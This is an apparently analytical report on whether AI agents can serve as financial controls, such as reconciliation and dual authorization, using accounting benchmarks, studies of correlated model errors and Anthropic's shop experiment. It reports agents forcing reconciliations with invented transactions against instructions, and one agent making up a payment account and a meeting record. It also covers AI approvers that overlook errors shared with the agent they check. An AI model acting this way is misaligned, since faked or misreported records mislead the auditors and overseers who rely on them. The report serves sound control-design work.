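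The auto-posting example is stronger evidence that COSO accepts agents in this role. When a match scores above the threshold and triggers no exception, no person decides whether to post it, so the agent has performed that step of the reconciliation. Elggren and colleagues come closer to saying so. They describe human review as the primary control and the AI as an assistive tool when a person reviews every output, but they treat the automated process as part of the control's design when people only monitor the agent and handle exceptions. In the second case, the auditor examines exception logs and the history of threshold changes instead of a reviewer's sign-off on each item. Elggren and colleagues add that such agents are not yet widely used in financial processes because ownership and governance are harder to define.

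COSO addresses accountability by giving each AI tool a named owner, who has the authority to change it and is responsible for its results. The company trains its staff to understand the system, and the people in charge face consequences for negligent oversight. If the agent pays for undelivered seals, the company can ask the agent's owner why no rule compared the bill with the warehouse count.

### Are principles enough?

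Supporters of COSO's approach argue that companies don't need a new set of rules for AI. According to FEI's *AI Is In Your Financial Processes. Are Your Internal Controls Ready?*, the COSO framework and SOX "remain sound", and a principles-based approach can stay useful as technology and regulators' expectations change. In the Journal of Accountancy's *COSO creates audit-ready guidance for governing generative AI*, Wood says that systems grounded in established control principles can be adaptable and ready for audit. Deloitte thinks the guidance works best when companies do not treat it as a "prescriptive rulebook".

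This flexibility is sensible because a single error threshold would be wrong for many companies. A rate of 0.2% might be harmless for $1,500 maintenance bills but unacceptable for $10 million equipment purchases. A rule that named particular models or tests would also soon be out of date. Audit standards already leave sample sizes to judgment, and companies have used the same framework for clerks, matching software and robots.

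The principles work best for ownership, access, change control and record-keeping, where companies can adapt what they already do for other software. They are much less helpful on how accurate an agent and how independent its checker must be. COSO suggests that the definition of a control failure may need to move from pass or fail towards tolerances for several measures, such as accuracy and data leakage. But management must still conclude each year that internal control is either effective or not, and COSO does not say how far an agent can exceed its tolerance before control is no longer effective. KPMG notes that the guidance describes what a reliable state requires without prescribing how to reach it, and that methods for testing AI are still developing.

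For now, companies and their auditors have to settle these numbers case by case. One company could validate its posting threshold on 1,150 matches and another on 25, and both could say they had followed COSO. If the second company needs an auditor's opinion on its controls, the auditor could object that 25 matches are too few.

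## Tests of AI agents on bookkeeping and reconciliation

Under AS 2201, the auditor has to check the competence of whoever performs a control, and COSO leaves companies to decide how accurate an agent must be. Several research groups and software vendors have tested agents on bookkeeping, and most publish an average accuracy score. An average may not show whether the agent gets the same task right every time or whether it reports a difference it cannot explain, and both matter for a control.

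### AccountingBench

In July 2025 Penrose, a company that sells accounting software, published AccountingBench, an early test of whether language models could keep a real company's books. Penrose used a year of data from a software business with millions of dollars in revenue and compared the models' balances with those of a certified public accountant (CPA). Team members described the set-up on the forum Hacker News. Each model started with the company's list of accounts and eight months of past transactions. It could query the database, run Python code and build its own tools. It closed the books one month at a time, and the ledger had to pass reconciliation checks against statements from the bank and other outside sources.

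In the first month, Claude 4's and Grok 4's balances were within 1% of the CPA's, according to the team's launch note. Errors then compounded in every model's books. Balances ended up more than 15% off, or about half a million dollars, according to the Penrose report quoted in Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won't replace you (yet)* (2025).

The errors compounded because each month began with the previous month's balances. In one case, a bank account's opening balance in the ledger differed from the bank statement by more than $100,000. When the models found such a gap, they tended to do nothing or to record the new month's transactions without removing duplicates, which left the next month's books in a worse state.

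The models still passed the reconciliation checks, sometimes by inventing transactions or pulling in unrelated ones until the numbers agreed. Penrose's instructions had explicitly forbidden this. One agent's log contains the line "Let me just find a historical transaction that would make up the difference". Penrose wrote that a human accountant would never do this, but a commenter in the thread replied that bookkeepers often do, and another said it is called a plug entry.

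AccountingBench covered one company, and Penrose charted only the best of three runs for each model, so a typical run was probably worse. The models are well over a year old, so the scores do not show what agents can do now. The forced entries remain relevant because newer tests have found similar behaviour.

### Average accuracy in newer tests

General-purpose models have improved at routine bookkeeping. Digits, another accounting software vendor, tests whether models assign transactions to the right account, using 17,792 transactions from more than 100 small businesses. In 2025, no general-purpose model exceeded 70%, according to Public Accountant. The best has since reached 81%, or 87% with extra tools and context, according to a later Digits report. A third vendor, DualEntry, tested 19 models on 101 accounting workflows, including bank reconciliation, and the best scored 77.3%, according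 to Accounting Today's *Generalist AI gets a C+ in accounting*. DualEntry's *Elon Musk's Grok Beat ChatGPT & Claude at Accounting* (2026) reports that the top score on the company's leaderboard had risen to 84.2%.

Digits also reports 97.8% for its own product, but that figure deserves more caution because the company sells the product it is evaluating. The improvement in general-purpose models is easier to believe, since it makes a specialized product less necessary. But even 87% accuracy would be poor for a control. At that rate, about 13,000 of the invoice company's 100,000 invoices would go to the wrong account.

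*APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on harder work, with 160 month-end tasks, including 61 reconciliations, at 10 simulated companies. The AI data company Mercor and the finance software company Ramp built the test. Accounting experts wrote the tasks and an average of about 14 yes-or-no criteria for grading each one. Nine models attempted every task eight times. The best, Claude Fable 5, met 56.4% of the criteria overall and 59.4% on reconciliations.

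To check the tasks, independent experts solved 20 of them from scratch. Their answers differed from the reference answers on only 3 of 276 criteria, which suggests that a competent accountant would score far higher than the best model. But the models' scores are low partly because models did so well on the original pool of 599 tasks that the researchers kept only the hardest companies. An agent would therefore probably get much more than 56% of ordinary month-end work right, and models released since July 2026 may do better on the hard tasks too.

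The reasons agents fail are more useful to a company than their scores. Benchek and colleagues classified 74 low-scoring runs by the three best models. Usually the agent found the right documents but reasoned badly about them. No run failed because the agent misused its software tools. In one case, Claude Fable 5 treated a programme director's report as a donor's written authorization and released $15,000 of restricted money. An agent that approves invoices could make the same kind of mistake by accepting a buyer's email as the budget holder's consent.

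### The same task eight times

Repeating each task shows how often an agent gets it entirely right and how consistently it does so. Mercor's *Introducing new APEX-Accounting benchmark, built with Ramp* reports as its main result that agents rarely succeed consistently. The table lists the four highest-scoring models.

| Model | Criteria met | Tasks fully correct, average run | Fully correct at least once in eight runs | Fully correct in all eight |
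|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 56.4% | 9.5% | 20.1% | 1.9% |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 52.6% | 7.7% | 21.5% | 1.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 51.5% | 8.4% | 17.9% | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 48.0% | 4.1% | 13.7% | 0.7% |

These figures also show whether running an agent again would help. If Claude Fable 5 had the same 9.5% chance of success on every task and every run, it would solve a task at least once in eight attempts with probability

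1 − (1 − 0.095)^8 ≈ 55%

It solved only 20.1% of the tasks at least once. It failed the other four-fifths or so in every run, so repeated runs would not have helped with those. On the tasks it did solve, it succeeded in roughly half of its runs (9.5 ÷ 20.1 ≈ 47%), and the company would still need a way to tell the good runs from the bad ones.

A control has to work all year, so even a much more reliable agent could fall short. Suppose an agent gets the invoice company's monthly bank reconciliation right 95% of the time. If its errors are independent, the chance that all 12 reconciliations are right is 0.95^12, or about 54%. People are inconsistent too, but the APEX study did not measure how consistently experts solve the same task, so it cannot show how much less consistent the agents are.

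### Reporting what does not match

A reconciliation is useful because it can show that the records disagree. Suppose a $4,800 payment left the invoice company's bank account twice but was recorded in the ledger only once. The $4,800 difference is the only sign of the second payment. If an agent reports the difference as unexplained, someone can call the bank. If the agent books $4,800 of "bank charges" to make the records agree, that sign disappears, and anyone who reads the finished reconciliation will think the cash account is correct.

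An agent can have higher average accuracy and still be worse at reconciliation. Suppose a bank account has 1,000 movements in a month, and ten of them have no valid match in the ledger. One agent matches the other 990 correctly but forces a match for the ten, so it is right on 99% of the items. A second agent matches 960 correctly and flags 40, including all ten real problems, so it is right on 97%. The second agent is more useful because it gives an accountant 40 items to check that include all ten problems, while the first agent hides them.

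Tumpati, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *FinBalance*, tested whether models report contradictions in financial records. They gave six models 710 sets of invoices, bank statements and other documents. In 230 of the sets, they planted a contradiction that made reconciliation impossible. The right response was to flag the contradiction, name its type and produce no balance sheet. In 1,380 attempts at these sets, the models noticed that something was wrong 80% of the time and named the right problem 72% of the time.

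The models' success depended heavily on the type of contradiction. They identified 98% of bank statements whose closing balance conflicted with the listed transactions, but only 68% of cases in which two incompatible transactions shared a reference. They caught 60% of invoices whose subtotal, tax and total did not add up, an error that a simple program would catch every time. They caught 23% of cases in which the documents did not support the recoverable tax. Most of the six models date from 2025, so newer ones may do better.

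The researchers then tried to help the models balance their accounts. After each attempt, a program compared the balance sheet with the model's own journal entries, listed the differences and gave the model one chance to revise. On a smaller set of 143 records, this raised the share of exactly correct balance sheets by 30 to 33 percentage points for three models. But the same models identified 3, 4 and 12 fewer of the 23 contradictory records, drops of 13, 17 and 52 percentage points. The smallest drop could be due to chance. Tumpati and colleagues explain that the feedback pushed the models to reconcile documents when they should have questioned them.

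AccountingBench's checks may have created the same pressure, since a model could finish a month only when the numbers agreed. A company that tells an agent to keep working until the difference is zero gives it a reason to force the numbers to match. The instructions and the software should therefore let the agent finish with items marked as unresolved, and the company should not judge the agent by how few it leaves.

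A zero difference can also mislead an agent that did not force it. In an APEX practice task set at a law firm, Muse Spark 1.1 found that the ledger of costs advanced for clients and the general ledger both showed zero, and concluded that the accounts needed no dollar adjustment. It missed $23,500 of lawyers' fees that someone had recorded in the wrong account. *OfficeTown* (2026) includes a reconciliation task built around this danger. One item is a $42.50 difference in card payments with missing settlement records, and the agent has to say what evidence it would need before anyone adjusts the books.

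Finding an exception also doesn't help unless someone receives the report. In one of the harder tasks in *Bank-World* (2026), agents had to separate supported receipts from unresolved ones and link follow-up requests to the right customer's file. Agents got the main answer right in 30 of 32 attempts but completed the task in only one. In the failures the researchers inspected, agents confused record numbers, left drafts unchanged or created follow-ups that were not linked to the customer's workflow.

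In *Priced, not passed* (Theodoro and Theodoro, 2026), agents audited the books and tax filings of simulated Brazilian companies, each with two planted defects. In 38–42% of the first study's runs, the agents used up their 60 permitted actions without reporting a finding. A company that took the lack of findings as a clean result would have been wrong in all of these runs. The researchers call these results exploratory because the agents could open a file with information about the defects, though this access makes the lack of findings more surprising.

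APEX's scores provide little evidence of whether an agent knows when to refuse a task or ask for clarification. Its researchers removed 24 tasks in which one of these was the right response, because there were few of them and they would have needed a person to respond. They acknowledge that accountants constantly use the skill of knowing when to ask.

### Agents that read and rules that match

Theodoro and Theodoro also compared agents with a program that applies fixed rules. In the first study, the program caught the type of error it was designed for at 28 of 30 companies, while the better of the two main agents caught 58% of those errors. The agent also caught 58% of the errors that required judgment, for which the program had no rules. These results suggest using both, but in a later study, an agent that searched for errors missed by a stronger set of rules added nine correct findings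 and 123 false ones.

The researchers got better results when they used the same model only to transcribe scanned pages and left the checking to the rules. They scored each system by the expected fines for missed errors plus the cost of investigating false findings. Transcription with rules cost less than the rules-and-agent combination at 54 of 60 simulated companies and never cost more. This study was also exploratory.

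*Automated Population-Level Audit Assurance via AI-Based Document Intelligence* (2026) describes a field case with the same division of labour. AI extracted balances, due dates and minimum payments from customer statements, and a program compared them with internal records. The program flagged six discrepancies, and auditors confirmed all six, but this does not show how many discrepancies the system missed.

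The invoice company could likewise let an agent read scanned delivery notes and leave the matching to a fixed rule. But if the agent misread a note, as in the pump-seal example, the rule would still pass the bill.

### Accountants who use AI

Evidence from real firms is more favourable, but it concerns people working with AI. Jung Ho Choi and Chloe Xie studied firms with AI-enabled bookkeeping software and found that accountants who used it closed their monthly books 7.5 days sooner, according to Public Accountant. These accountants moved 8.5% of their time from data entry to work such as client communication and quality checks, their ledgers were 12% more detailed, and quality did not fall. Choi and Xie also surveyed 277 accountants, who said that AI improved their work, according to Benchek and colleagues.

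An accountant in such a firm can notice a strange match and ask the client about it, so the results support using AI as a preparer. They do not show that the software could perform the control without the accountant.

### Testing an agent on one company's invoices

The invoice company would learn more from testing the agent on its own invoices than from any public score, because results vary so much between tasks. Two recent benchmarks offer designs it could use. In *AGIBenchmark* (2026), an agent compares six supplier invoices with purchase orders and delivery receipts. It passes only if it posts all the matching invoices and no others, and lists every discrepancy correctly. In one version, a corrected receipt shows that some units were rejected, so an invoice that used to match no longer does. In another, the system returns "submitted" after the first posting, and the agent has to check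 the ledger to find out what happened.

*AppSci-Bench* (2026) has models build a tool that screens supplier invoices, then tests it on 60 invoices. Besides overall accuracy, it separately scores the share of faulty invoices that the tool flags, because a missed fault is the costly error. The invoice company should do the same, and its test should include items with no right match, such as a payment with no invoice.

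The company should also run the test several times and record how often the agent changes its answer. Running the earlier test of 45 planted errors five times gives 225 results but covers only 45 different errors. The extra runs measure consistency, but they do not show how the agent handles errors that the company did not think to include.

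## Dual authorization when both parties are language models

Dual authorization requires two parties to approve a transaction before it takes effect. Companies have long applied this rule to staff. If an AI agent makes too many mistakes, a company can easily apply the same rule in software by having one agent prepare each payment and another approve it. Anthropic tried having one agent approve another's decisions in a small shop. The second approval is less useful if both agents are often wrong about the same invoice.

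### What a second approval is worth

Suppose the preparer and the approver each work out what the company owes on an invoice, and the approver does not see the preparer's answer. The preparer is wrong with probability *p* and the approver with probability *q*. If only one is wrong, their answers differ and someone can investigate, so the danger is that both are wrong.

If the errors are independent, the chance that both are wrong is *pq*. But some invoices are harder than others, and the two parties may have the same blind spots. To allow for this, let *A* equal 1 when the preparer is wrong and 0 otherwise, and let *B* do the same for the approver. The covariance of *A* and *B* is the amount by which joint errors exceed the chance level, P(both wrong) − *pq*. Dividing it by the two standard deviations, √(*p*(1−*p*)) and √(*q*(1−*q*)), gives the correlation ρ. Rearranged, this becomes:

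P(both wrong) = *pq* + ρ√(*p*(1−*p*)*q*(1−*q*))

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) applies the same formula to two models that accept the same false claim. The first term is the overlap that chance alone would produce, and the second is the extra overlap from correlated errors.

If each party is wrong on 2% of the invoice company's 100,000 invoices, one party working alone would let through 2,000 errors. Two parties would let through 40 by chance, plus 1,960 times ρ, the correlation between their errors.

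| Correlation ρ | Invoices both get wrong | Preparer's errors that the approver exposes | Correct drafts that the approver disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 98% | 1,960 |
| 0.1 | 236 | 88% | 1,764 |
| 0.5 | 1,020 | 49% | 980 |
| 1 | 2,000 | 0% | 0 |

A correlation of 0.1 between the two models' errors lets through almost six times as many errors as independence would. Errors are rare in the example, so the models would seldom both err by chance, and even this small correlation adds more joint errors than chance produces.

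A more accurate approver also helps, because an error gets through only if the approver misses it. If the approver errs on 0.5% of 100,000 invoices, at most 500 errors can get through, however similar the two agents are.

The company can estimate the overlap without checking a whole year of invoices. It can take 100 invoices that the preparer got wrong, mix them with correct ones, and count how many of the 100 the approver also gets wrong. If the approver gets 30 wrong, about 600 of the preparer's 2,000 errors would get through, which corresponds to a ρ of about 0.29. This estimate is probably optimistic, since the errors a company knows about tend to be easier to find.

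The formula covers joint errors but not wrong rejections, which are in the last column of the table. If staff need ten minutes to settle each dispute, 1,960 wrong rejections take about 327 hours a year. Disputes also become rarer as ρ rises, so a company that sees fewer of them might conclude that its agents have improved when they may only have become more alike.

The formula also treats every joint error as a payment that goes through. If one agent arrives at $4,800 and the other at $5,200 when the right amount is $4,000, both are wrong, but the mismatch would still alert someone. This protection disappears if the approver only answers yes or no to the preparer's draft.

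Deliberate fraud is the most serious omission. The 2% error rates are averages over ordinary invoices, but a fraudster chooses which invoice to send. Two agents whose errors on honest invoices are independent could still both approve an invoice designed to deceive them.

### What the two agents may share

Two agents can have different names and roles but still share dependencies. The table lists five such dependencies, with examples from the invoice company. Buying the second agent's model from another developer addresses only the first.

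| Shared by both agents | How this defeats the check | Would another developer's model help? |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Both misread the same unusual delivery note | Partly |
| Instructions | Both follow a rule that overlooks credits on a separate page | No |
| Source documents | Both read the same forged invoice | Little |
| Credentials | One log-in can prepare a payment and approve it | No |
| The person who configures them | One person can change both agents' behaviour | No |

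KPMG warns that segregation of duties is at greater risk when agents share a model, because they lack the "diverse perspectives" that help people check each other. It suggests companies ask whether their agents use the same model and whether the coordinating agent is allowed to choose models for the others. If so, that agent could assign both tasks in a dual authorization to the cheaper model, even if the company pays for models from two developers.

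Agents in a workflow may also share a memory. If the preparer misreads a delivery note and stores "240 seals received", the approver may treat that entry as fact and never open the note, so both approvals depend on the same reading of the evidence.

A payment system can require two user accounts for every payment, but this rule only works if each agent has its own account. If the agents share one, the preparer could submit the approval itself, and a thief would need only one password.

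A forged invoice can get past two agents that share nothing except the document. Suppose a criminal copies the pump-seal supplier's letterhead, quotes a genuine order number and requests payment of $4,800 to a new bank account. The order exists, the seals have arrived and the total is right. Both agents could read the invoice correctly and still approve the payment, because the false statement is in the invoice. The criminal could also test several drafts on commercially available models before sending one. A second reading of the same file does little to catch the forgery, so the approver would need separate evidence, such as the bank account the company verified when it first registered the supplier.

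An administrator who configures both agents can commit fraud without an accomplice. The administrator could add a line to each agent's instructions saying that bills from a certain supplier need no purchase order, then send bills from a shell company with that name. COSO's rule that configurers should not approve the output does not prevent this, because when the approver is also an agent, one administrator can control both approvals without breaking the rule.

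The remedy is to have different people administer the two agents, with neither able to change the settings of the other's agent. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), uses the term "singular governance" for a system in which one organization governs every agent. That organization can impose any separation it likes without another company's agreement, but it can also give a single employee control of every agent.

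### Do models make the same mistakes?

Researchers have mainly used exam questions and similar tasks with known answers to measure how much models' errors overlap. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on one public leaderboard and of 71 models to 14,042 questions on another, Helm. Among the questions that both models in a pair got wrong, they counted how often the two chose the same answer.

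On Helm, when two models both answered a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Chance would give one in three, because each question had three wrong options. On the first leaderboard, the rate was 42%, against 13% by chance. A Google model and a model from the company Writer chose the same answer on 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

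Unlike ρ, this quantity measures the share of joint errors that would go unnoticed if the company compared two separate answers. Suppose ρ is 0.5 and the invoice agents are both wrong on 1,020 invoices. If their wrong answers matched 60% of the time, about 610 errors would go unnoticed and about 410 would show up as disagreements. An invoice has more than three possible wrong amounts, but some mistakes, such as overlooking a credit, would lead both agents to the same amount.

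Models from the same company agreed more often on wrong answers, by about 7 percentage points on the first leaderboard and 2 on Helm. More accurate models' errors were also more alike, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for shared developers.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, using a different measure. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. Two very accurate models agree on most questions simply because both are usually right, so the measure subtracts the agreement expected from their accuracy alone. It also accounts for the probability each model gives to each answer. A score of 0 means that two models agree no more than independent models of the same accuracy would.

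They also tested models as judges, a role closer to an approver's. Nine models marked the free-text answers of 39 others as right or wrong without an answer key, and every judge gave higher marks to models that resembled it. One large Qwen model judged 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct but only 67% of a large Llama model's, although the Llama model did better on the multiple-choice version of the test (51% against 41%). Similarity was still linked to higher marks after the researchers controlled for accuracy. An approver may therefore be most lenient towards preparers that tend to make the same mistakes it does.

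### Does a different developer help?

Studies from 2026 test newer models and show that a model's developer is a weak guide to independence. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) compared 15 models from nine developers on mixed exam questions and on a harder set. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) had models choose the better of two responses and compared their choices with trusted labels. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) asked nine models whether one sentence follows from another. *Hidden Clones* (2026) covers 17 models that answer questions about images, a skill an agent needs to read scanned invoices.

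Gorbett and colleagues studied 15 open-weight models, whose internals anyone can download. They used the models' written answers and also trained simple classifiers, called probes, to detect from a model's internal activity whether it treats a claim as true. The table uses results from one of their two types of probe. Its last column applies each correlation to the invoice company, assuming each agent is wrong 2% of the time.

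| Study | ρ, same developer or model family | ρ, different ones | Invoices both would get wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen, mixed questions | 0.53 | 0.46 | 1,080 → 940 |
| Chen, harder questions | 0.40 | 0.38 | 820 → 780 |
| Hossain and colleagues | 0.40 | 0.42 | 820 → 860 |
| Kohli | 0.44 | 0.39 | 900 → 800 |
| *Hidden Clones* | 0.67 | 0.53 | 1,350 → 1,080 |
| Gorbett and colleagues | 0.36 | 0.26 | 750 → 550 |

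Switching to another developer's model would remove at most about a quarter of the joint errors, and in one study it would add a few. Every figure in the last column is far above the 40 errors that independent agents would leave.

Gorbett and colleagues are even more sceptical about the benefit of pairing models from different families. In their data, pairs from different families both accepted a false claim 8.9% of the time, against 9.8% for pairs from the same family. With the other type of probe, pairs from different families did slightly worse. But the probes were wrong on about a fifth of the claims, so chance produced much of the overlap. At a 2% error rate, few errors would overlap by chance, and the same drop in correlation would remove a larger share of the joint errors. A second model from a different family may therefore be more useful to a company with accurate agents than this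 study suggests.

Using the same model twice is probably worse than using two models from one developer. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), errors on estimation questions had a correlation of about 0.91 between two answers from the same model and 0.59 between answers from different models. Models from the same family did not make detectably more similar errors than other models did. The models were small, so these figures may not apply to the strongest ones.

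A company also can't rely on any one pair of developers for every task. In *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), Claude's and Gemini's deviations were almost uncorrelated across 62 tasks, at 0.12, while a group of other models averaged 0.90. But when Kohli compared nine models, the most correlated pair was a Claude model and a Gemini model, at 0.60. The two studies used different tasks and measures, so a company would have to test a pair on its own invoices.

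The strongest models had some of the most correlated errors. Hossain and colleagues found that GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 chose the right response about 92% of the time, but their errors correlated at 0.56. The correlation between the errors of strong models and those of weaker open-weight models was only 0.07.

This suggests pairing a strong preparer with a weaker approver, but the weaker approver would wrongly reject far more items. On Hossain and colleagues' figures, two strong models that are each wrong on 8% of items would both be wrong on about 4.8%. If the approver were instead an open-weight model that is wrong on 34% of items, both would be wrong on about 3.6%. But that approver would dispute the preparer's correct answer on about 30% of all items, compared with about 3% for the strong approver. For the invoice company, that would be about 30,000 needless disputes a year.

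Some of the correlation among strong models may come from mistakes in the answer key, because two models that both answer correctly will both be marked wrong wherever the key is wrong. If 4% of the labels were wrong and each model independently erred on 4% of items, the correlation between their measured errors would be about 0.46. Hossain and colleagues found that randomly changing up to 10% of the labels barely affected their estimate for ten open-weight judges, but those judges made so many errors of their own that bad labels mattered less. The amount a company owes on an invoice is usually less debatable than which of two responses is better, so the correlation on invoices could be lower.

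Adding a third or fourth agent brings diminishing returns. If *n* judges have an average error correlation of ρ, they carry about as much information as *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent ones. Kohli's nine models came from seven families but were worth only about 2.2 independent judges. Even this figure may be too high for the errors that matter most, because average pairwise correlations can understate how often all the models fail together. Chen tested 67 models on mathematics problems, and all 67 missed 5.2% of them, about two and a half times the rate that the pairwise correlations implied. That estimate rests on only 17 problems.

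### When one model reviews another's work

In most of these experiments, two models answer the same question separately. An approver usually sees finished work and decides whether to accept it, and the results for that task are more mixed.

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, make the best case for using different models. They tested 37 models on nine sets of problems in areas such as logic, mathematics and general knowledge. They measured the benefit of checking as the share of accepted answers that were right, minus the share of answers that were right without a check. Checking helped most when the checker came from another model family and least when it was the same model. Models that were better at solving problems were also more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or their own family, but slightly less likely to accept wrong answers from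 other families.

In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 code samples, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6. Two fresh reviews by the same Claude model found 42.7% of the errors. Replacing one of them with a review by GPT-5.4 raised the share to 56.7%. But the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from using a better reviewer. The Claude reviews are also harder to verify because their records lack the raw output.

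Song also describes an earlier pilot in which later reviewers could see earlier reviewers' conclusions and only confirmed them. The pilot was small, but it suggests an inexpensive precaution for the invoice company. The approver should receive the order, the delivery receipt and the bill, but not the preparer's answer, and a program should then compare the two answers.

The results for current coding agents are much worse. Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, had ten models review 2,180 pieces of finished code, half of them wrong. The reviewers were right 53% of the time, barely better than guessing. The Claude, GLM and Kimi models accepted 77–95% of the wrong code. The GPT models were stricter, but rejected 41–58% of the correct code.

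If an approver treated the invoice company's drafts the same way, a lenient one would pass at least 1,540 of the preparer's 2,000 errors, and a strict one would hold up at least 40,000 correct payments. These figures are probably too pessimistic because invoices are simpler than software. The code was also a hard test because the agents that wrote it had already tested it and declared it finished, which would have removed many of the obvious mistakes. But a preparer that checks its own work before submitting it would also leave the approver with the difficult mistakes.

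An outside check worked better. When Cuadron and Gupta told the agents that a request had failed hidden tests and gave them one chance to repair it, the share of 20-request projects they completed rose from 51% to 59%. At the invoice company, the fixed rule that compares billed quantities with the warehouse's count could serve as the outside check.

### Are two people more independent?

The obvious reply to KPMG is that human approvers have a lot in common too. A clerk and a manager may have taken the same training course, use the same checklist and trust the same long-standing suppliers. A junior approver may hesitate to question a senior colleague's work. The bias towards similar work also has a human parallel. Goel and colleagues cite research in which recruiters preferred candidates whose skills resembled their own.

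The available figures still suggest that people's errors are less correlated than language models' errors, at least when the people work separately. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini correlated at 0.74 to 0.82. The paper gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters, based on earlier research. At the invoice company, correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 would leave about 240 to 630 joint errors.

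Kohli estimates that a panel of people is equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent judges, compared with 2.2 to 2.5 for nine models on the same tasks. The estimate for people is based on the pooled answers of 100 people per question and treats them as interchangeable. It can show that some questions are hard for everyone, but not that two particular colleagues share a habit or that one defers to the other. None of these studies had accountants check each other's payments.

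Deference can eliminate most of the human advantage. Suppose the clerk and the manager each err on 2% of 100,000 invoices, with a correlation of 0.1 when the manager examines the documents. If the manager signs half the invoices without looking, all 1,000 of the clerk's errors in that half get through, along with 118 from the other half. That total of 1,118 implies a correlation of 0.55, almost the same as Hossain and colleagues found among the three frontier models.

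Pairwise correlations also don't capture the benefit of dividing approvals among several people. If five managers share the approvals, one manager's blind spot affects about a fifth of the 100,000 invoices, whereas a single approving agent's blind spot affects all of them.

A company might get more independence by pairing an agent with a person. Kohli found only a weak correlation (0.30) between the questions that divided the models and those that divided people. This hints that people and models find different items difficult, though it does not measure how often they make the same mistakes. A human approver would add that independence only by examining each invoice before seeing the agent's answer, which would be slow for 100,000 invoices. The company could reserve this review for new suppliers, changed bank accounts and large payments, where a joint error would cost the most.

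## Anthropic's shop, where one agent approved another's decisions

Benchmarks can measure how often two models make the same mistake, but not how an agent behaves when another agent keeps asking it for approval. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, tried such an arrangement in 2025 in Project Vend, at a small shop in its San Francisco office. The approving agent's job was much like that of a manager who decides on a payables clerk's exceptions, although the project did not involve financial reporting.

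### One agent runs the shop

In the first phase, described in Anthropic's *Project Vend*, one agent ran the shop alone for about a month. Anthropic and Andon Labs, which evaluates AI safety, told a Claude Sonnet 3.7 model nicknamed Claudius to make a profit. The shop was a small refrigerator, some baskets and a self-checkout tablet. Claudius chose the stock, set the prices, reordered goods and answered customers on Slack. Andon Labs' staff filled the shelves and, without telling Claudius, also acted as the wholesaler.

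Claudius lost money. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, handed out discount codes to people who asked, and gave some items away. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that costs $15 online, Claudius only said it would keep the request in mind. After an employee pointed out that almost every customer qualified for the 25% staff discount, Claudius announced that it would abolish discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

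Two of Claudius's other mistakes would be more serious in an accounts department. For a time, it told customers to send payments to an account it had made up. Its notes also recorded a meeting with Anthropic's security staff that never took place. If the invoice company's auditor relied on an agent's own notes, they could mistake a similar entry for evidence that someone had approved a payment.

Anthropic blamed many of the failures on poor tools and instructions, and speculated that Claude's training as a helpful assistant made it too willing to grant requests. It also warned of cascading effects if several agents built on similar models go wrong for similar reasons. In the next phase, it put one Claude agent in charge of another.

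### A chief executive for the shopkeeper

In the second phase, described in Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), Claudius ran on newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5. Anthropic added an agent called Seymour Cash, which managed Claudius as chief executive, and another called Clothius, which designed merchandise. It also expanded the business by adding a second machine in San Francisco and one each in New York and London.

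The chief executive agent set targets, such as selling 100 items in a week, and Claudius reported to it in a Slack channel. The Decoder notes that Anthropic's diagram shows the chief executive agent at the top of the system.

| Party | What it did | Main limit on it |
|---|---|---|
| Claudius | Researched products, quoted prices, took orders, sent payment links | Could not pay suppliers, and had to ask the chief executive agent about financial decisions |
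| Seymour Cash | Set targets and decided on requests for lenient treatment of customers | Instructions to protect profits |
| Clothius | Designed and ordered custom merchandise | Confined to merchandise |
| People | Confirmed Claudius's purchases, delivered goods, changed the agents' instructions, stepped in when needed | None within the shop |

Some limits on Claudius were much stronger than others. The chief executive agent told Claudius in a chat message to get approval for financial decisions and not to set prices with a margin below 50%. Anthropic mentions no software that would have stopped Claudius from ignoring either rule. But Claudius had no access to a payment interface, so it could not buy anything until a person agreed.

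The chief executive agent's figures weren't reliable either. In the same message, the agent reported revenue of $2,649.20 against a quarterly target of $15,000, but put the remaining gap at $12,287.25, which is $63.55 too low.

### Fewer discounts, more refunds

After Anthropic added a chief executive agent, the number of discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items by half. The agent denied more than 100 of Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently, but it approved about eight times as many, which implies more than 800 approvals and a denial rate of about 11%.

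Meanwhile, refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Anthropic points out that both give up all the revenue, whereas a discount usually gives up only part. It did not publish the amounts, so the table uses hypothetical ones to show how the changes could cancel out.

| Concession | Number before | Number after | Cost before | Cost after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discounts of $2 | 100 | 20 | $200 | $40 |
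| Free items worth $5 | 20 | 10 | $100 | $50 |
| Refunds of $5 | 20 | 60 | $100 | $300 |
| Store credits of $5 | 10 | 20 | $50 | $100 |
| Total | 150 | 110 | $450 | $490 |

In this example, the shop makes fewer concessions but spends more on them. A company that counted only discounts would conclude that the new approver was working well. The invoice company could be misled in the same way if its approving agent stopped more overpriced bills but let through more bills without a delivery receipt.

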